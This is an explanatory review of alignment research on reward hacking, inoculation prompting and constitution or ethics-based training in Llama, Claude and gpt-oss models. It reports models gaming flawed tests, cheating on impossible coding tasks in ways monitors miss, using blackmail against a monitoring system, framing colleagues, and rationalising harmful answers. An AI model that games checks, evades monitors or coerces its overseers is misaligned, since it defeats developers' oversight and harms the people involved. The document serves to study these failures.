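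A plausible explanation is that the model's understanding of the prompt affects what it learns from the reward. Rewarding a hack also rewards disobedience if the developer has forbidden hacking, but it rewards following instructions if the developer has asked for the hack.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hints about two ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end. They then measured misconduct with an automated auditor and two fictional scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague.

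Misconduct rose with hacking, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, misconduct stayed close to the level seen in models that had never hacked. Jose and Stastny trained five copies of the model in each of these conditions, so a single lucky run can't explain the result. However, they cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. Learning to hack also doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no severe emergent misalignment after training a smaller model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to hack.

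Whether a model uses a hack it has learned can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the training prompt included an extra sentence, and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence for testing. This helps if the sentence never appears in real use. But inoculation prompting doesn't fix the grader, and Jose and Stastny warn that it can make models learn to hack sooner.

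### Approval without protection

Jose and Stastny also asked whether developers could get the benefit of the prompt by changing the model's beliefs in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The training appeared to change the model's beliefs. The model spoke favourably of hacking, defended this view in debates, and approved of its own hacked solutions more than the original model did.

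It then went through the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, and ended up behaving worse than models that had never seen the documents. The new belief did not work like the prompt, which kept hacking from leading to other misconduct.

| Model after learning to hack | Runs | Misconduct score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| With documents approving of hacking | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

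All four runs with the documents scored higher than all five without. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents made the model more willing to use blackmail against the monitoring system. The result stayed much the same when Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail scenario.

The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct instead of replacing it. They did create a new association when the documents linked hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to hack adopted those opinions. So a model's stated view of hacking was a poor guide to what it would learn from being rewarded for hacking, even when that view held up under questioning.

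### Teaching the reasons

If a model's understanding doesn't automatically guide its behaviour, developers can try to train the model to act on what it understands. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

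Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting worked much better, as did conversations in which the model advised a user facing the dilemma.

| Training material | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 15% |
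| Examples that also give reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on advice took only one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. The result is also better evidence that the training carried over to new situations, because the model learned from giving advice but had to act in the test. This model also did better than the others on a broader automated audit.

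In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### When the reward contradicts the lesson

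Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when later training rewards the opposite of what a model was taught. They gave gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. The last two are easy to measure because the original model had no such preferences. The model learned the rules first from documents and example answers, then from reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it followed them.

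The model followed the rule against gaming evaluations more on some tasks than on others. It gamed less than before on simple written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many times it used words like "grateful". But when asked to make impossible repairs to software projects, it cheated about as often as the original model, even before any training had rewarded cheating.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained both models in coding environments with loopholes. The original model's cheating rate on short impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the model with the constitution learned to cheat as well. Using about a quarter of the training to reward it for following the constitution did not reduce its cheating on coding tasks, but it still cheated about half as often as the original model on the simple written tasks.

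A second experiment shows more clearly how a model can retain a rule and still break it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the models with constitutions to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all.

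Developers could look for such arguments in a model's reasoning. But Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models increasingly solve problems without writing out how, so the arguments may not always appear. On the software repairs, even with the reasoning available, monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

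### Do the two studies conflict?

The results look contradictory, but the later training pushed the models in different directions.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Khursheed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | gpt-oss-20b |
| Lessons | Advice, constitution, stories | Five rules, with or without reasons |
| Later training rewarded | Harmless behaviour | Breaking a rule |
| Main tests | Fictional dilemmas | Impossible coding tasks, disguised harmful requests |
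| Outcome | The improvement lasted | The models learned to break the rule |

Kutasov and colleagues write that they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. Khursheed and colleagues found that some effects of the training persisted outside the behaviour they rewarded. Both sets of results fit the view that teaching a model how to behave helps where the reward is neutral or agrees with the teaching, and fails where the reward consistently favours the opposite.

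The studies do disagree about how much reasons matter. Khursheed and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a constitution gave no reason for its rules, said only that the constitution required them, or justified them by America's interests. However, these reasons were statements attached to a rule, while Kutasov and colleagues used answers that worked through an ethical problem. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect.

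Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark, not an experimental result, but it fits both studies. In one, examples of resisting temptation barely helped with similar temptations. In the other, a rule against gaming evaluations worked for thank-you notes but not for software repairs. Developers can learn from the advice experiment, but it is an exception and doesn't show that such training usually transfers so well.

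### Knowing a goal and pursuing it

Understanding the intended goal is therefore different from being trained to pursue it. There is strong evidence that understanding alone is not enough, because models from more than one company have broken rules they could state, sometimes while writing about the rule. The evidence about how much understanding helps is much weaker. None of these experiments varied a model's understanding of a goal while keeping the rest of its training the same. The most direct tests of training against a rule used one fairly small model, and every coding environment in them had a loophole, which is harsher than ordinary training.

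Understanding what was meant may be most useful when an agent can report a problem instead of having to work around it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, usually reported contradictory tests. Like He and Dragan's program, such a report gives a developer a case in which the written goal fails.
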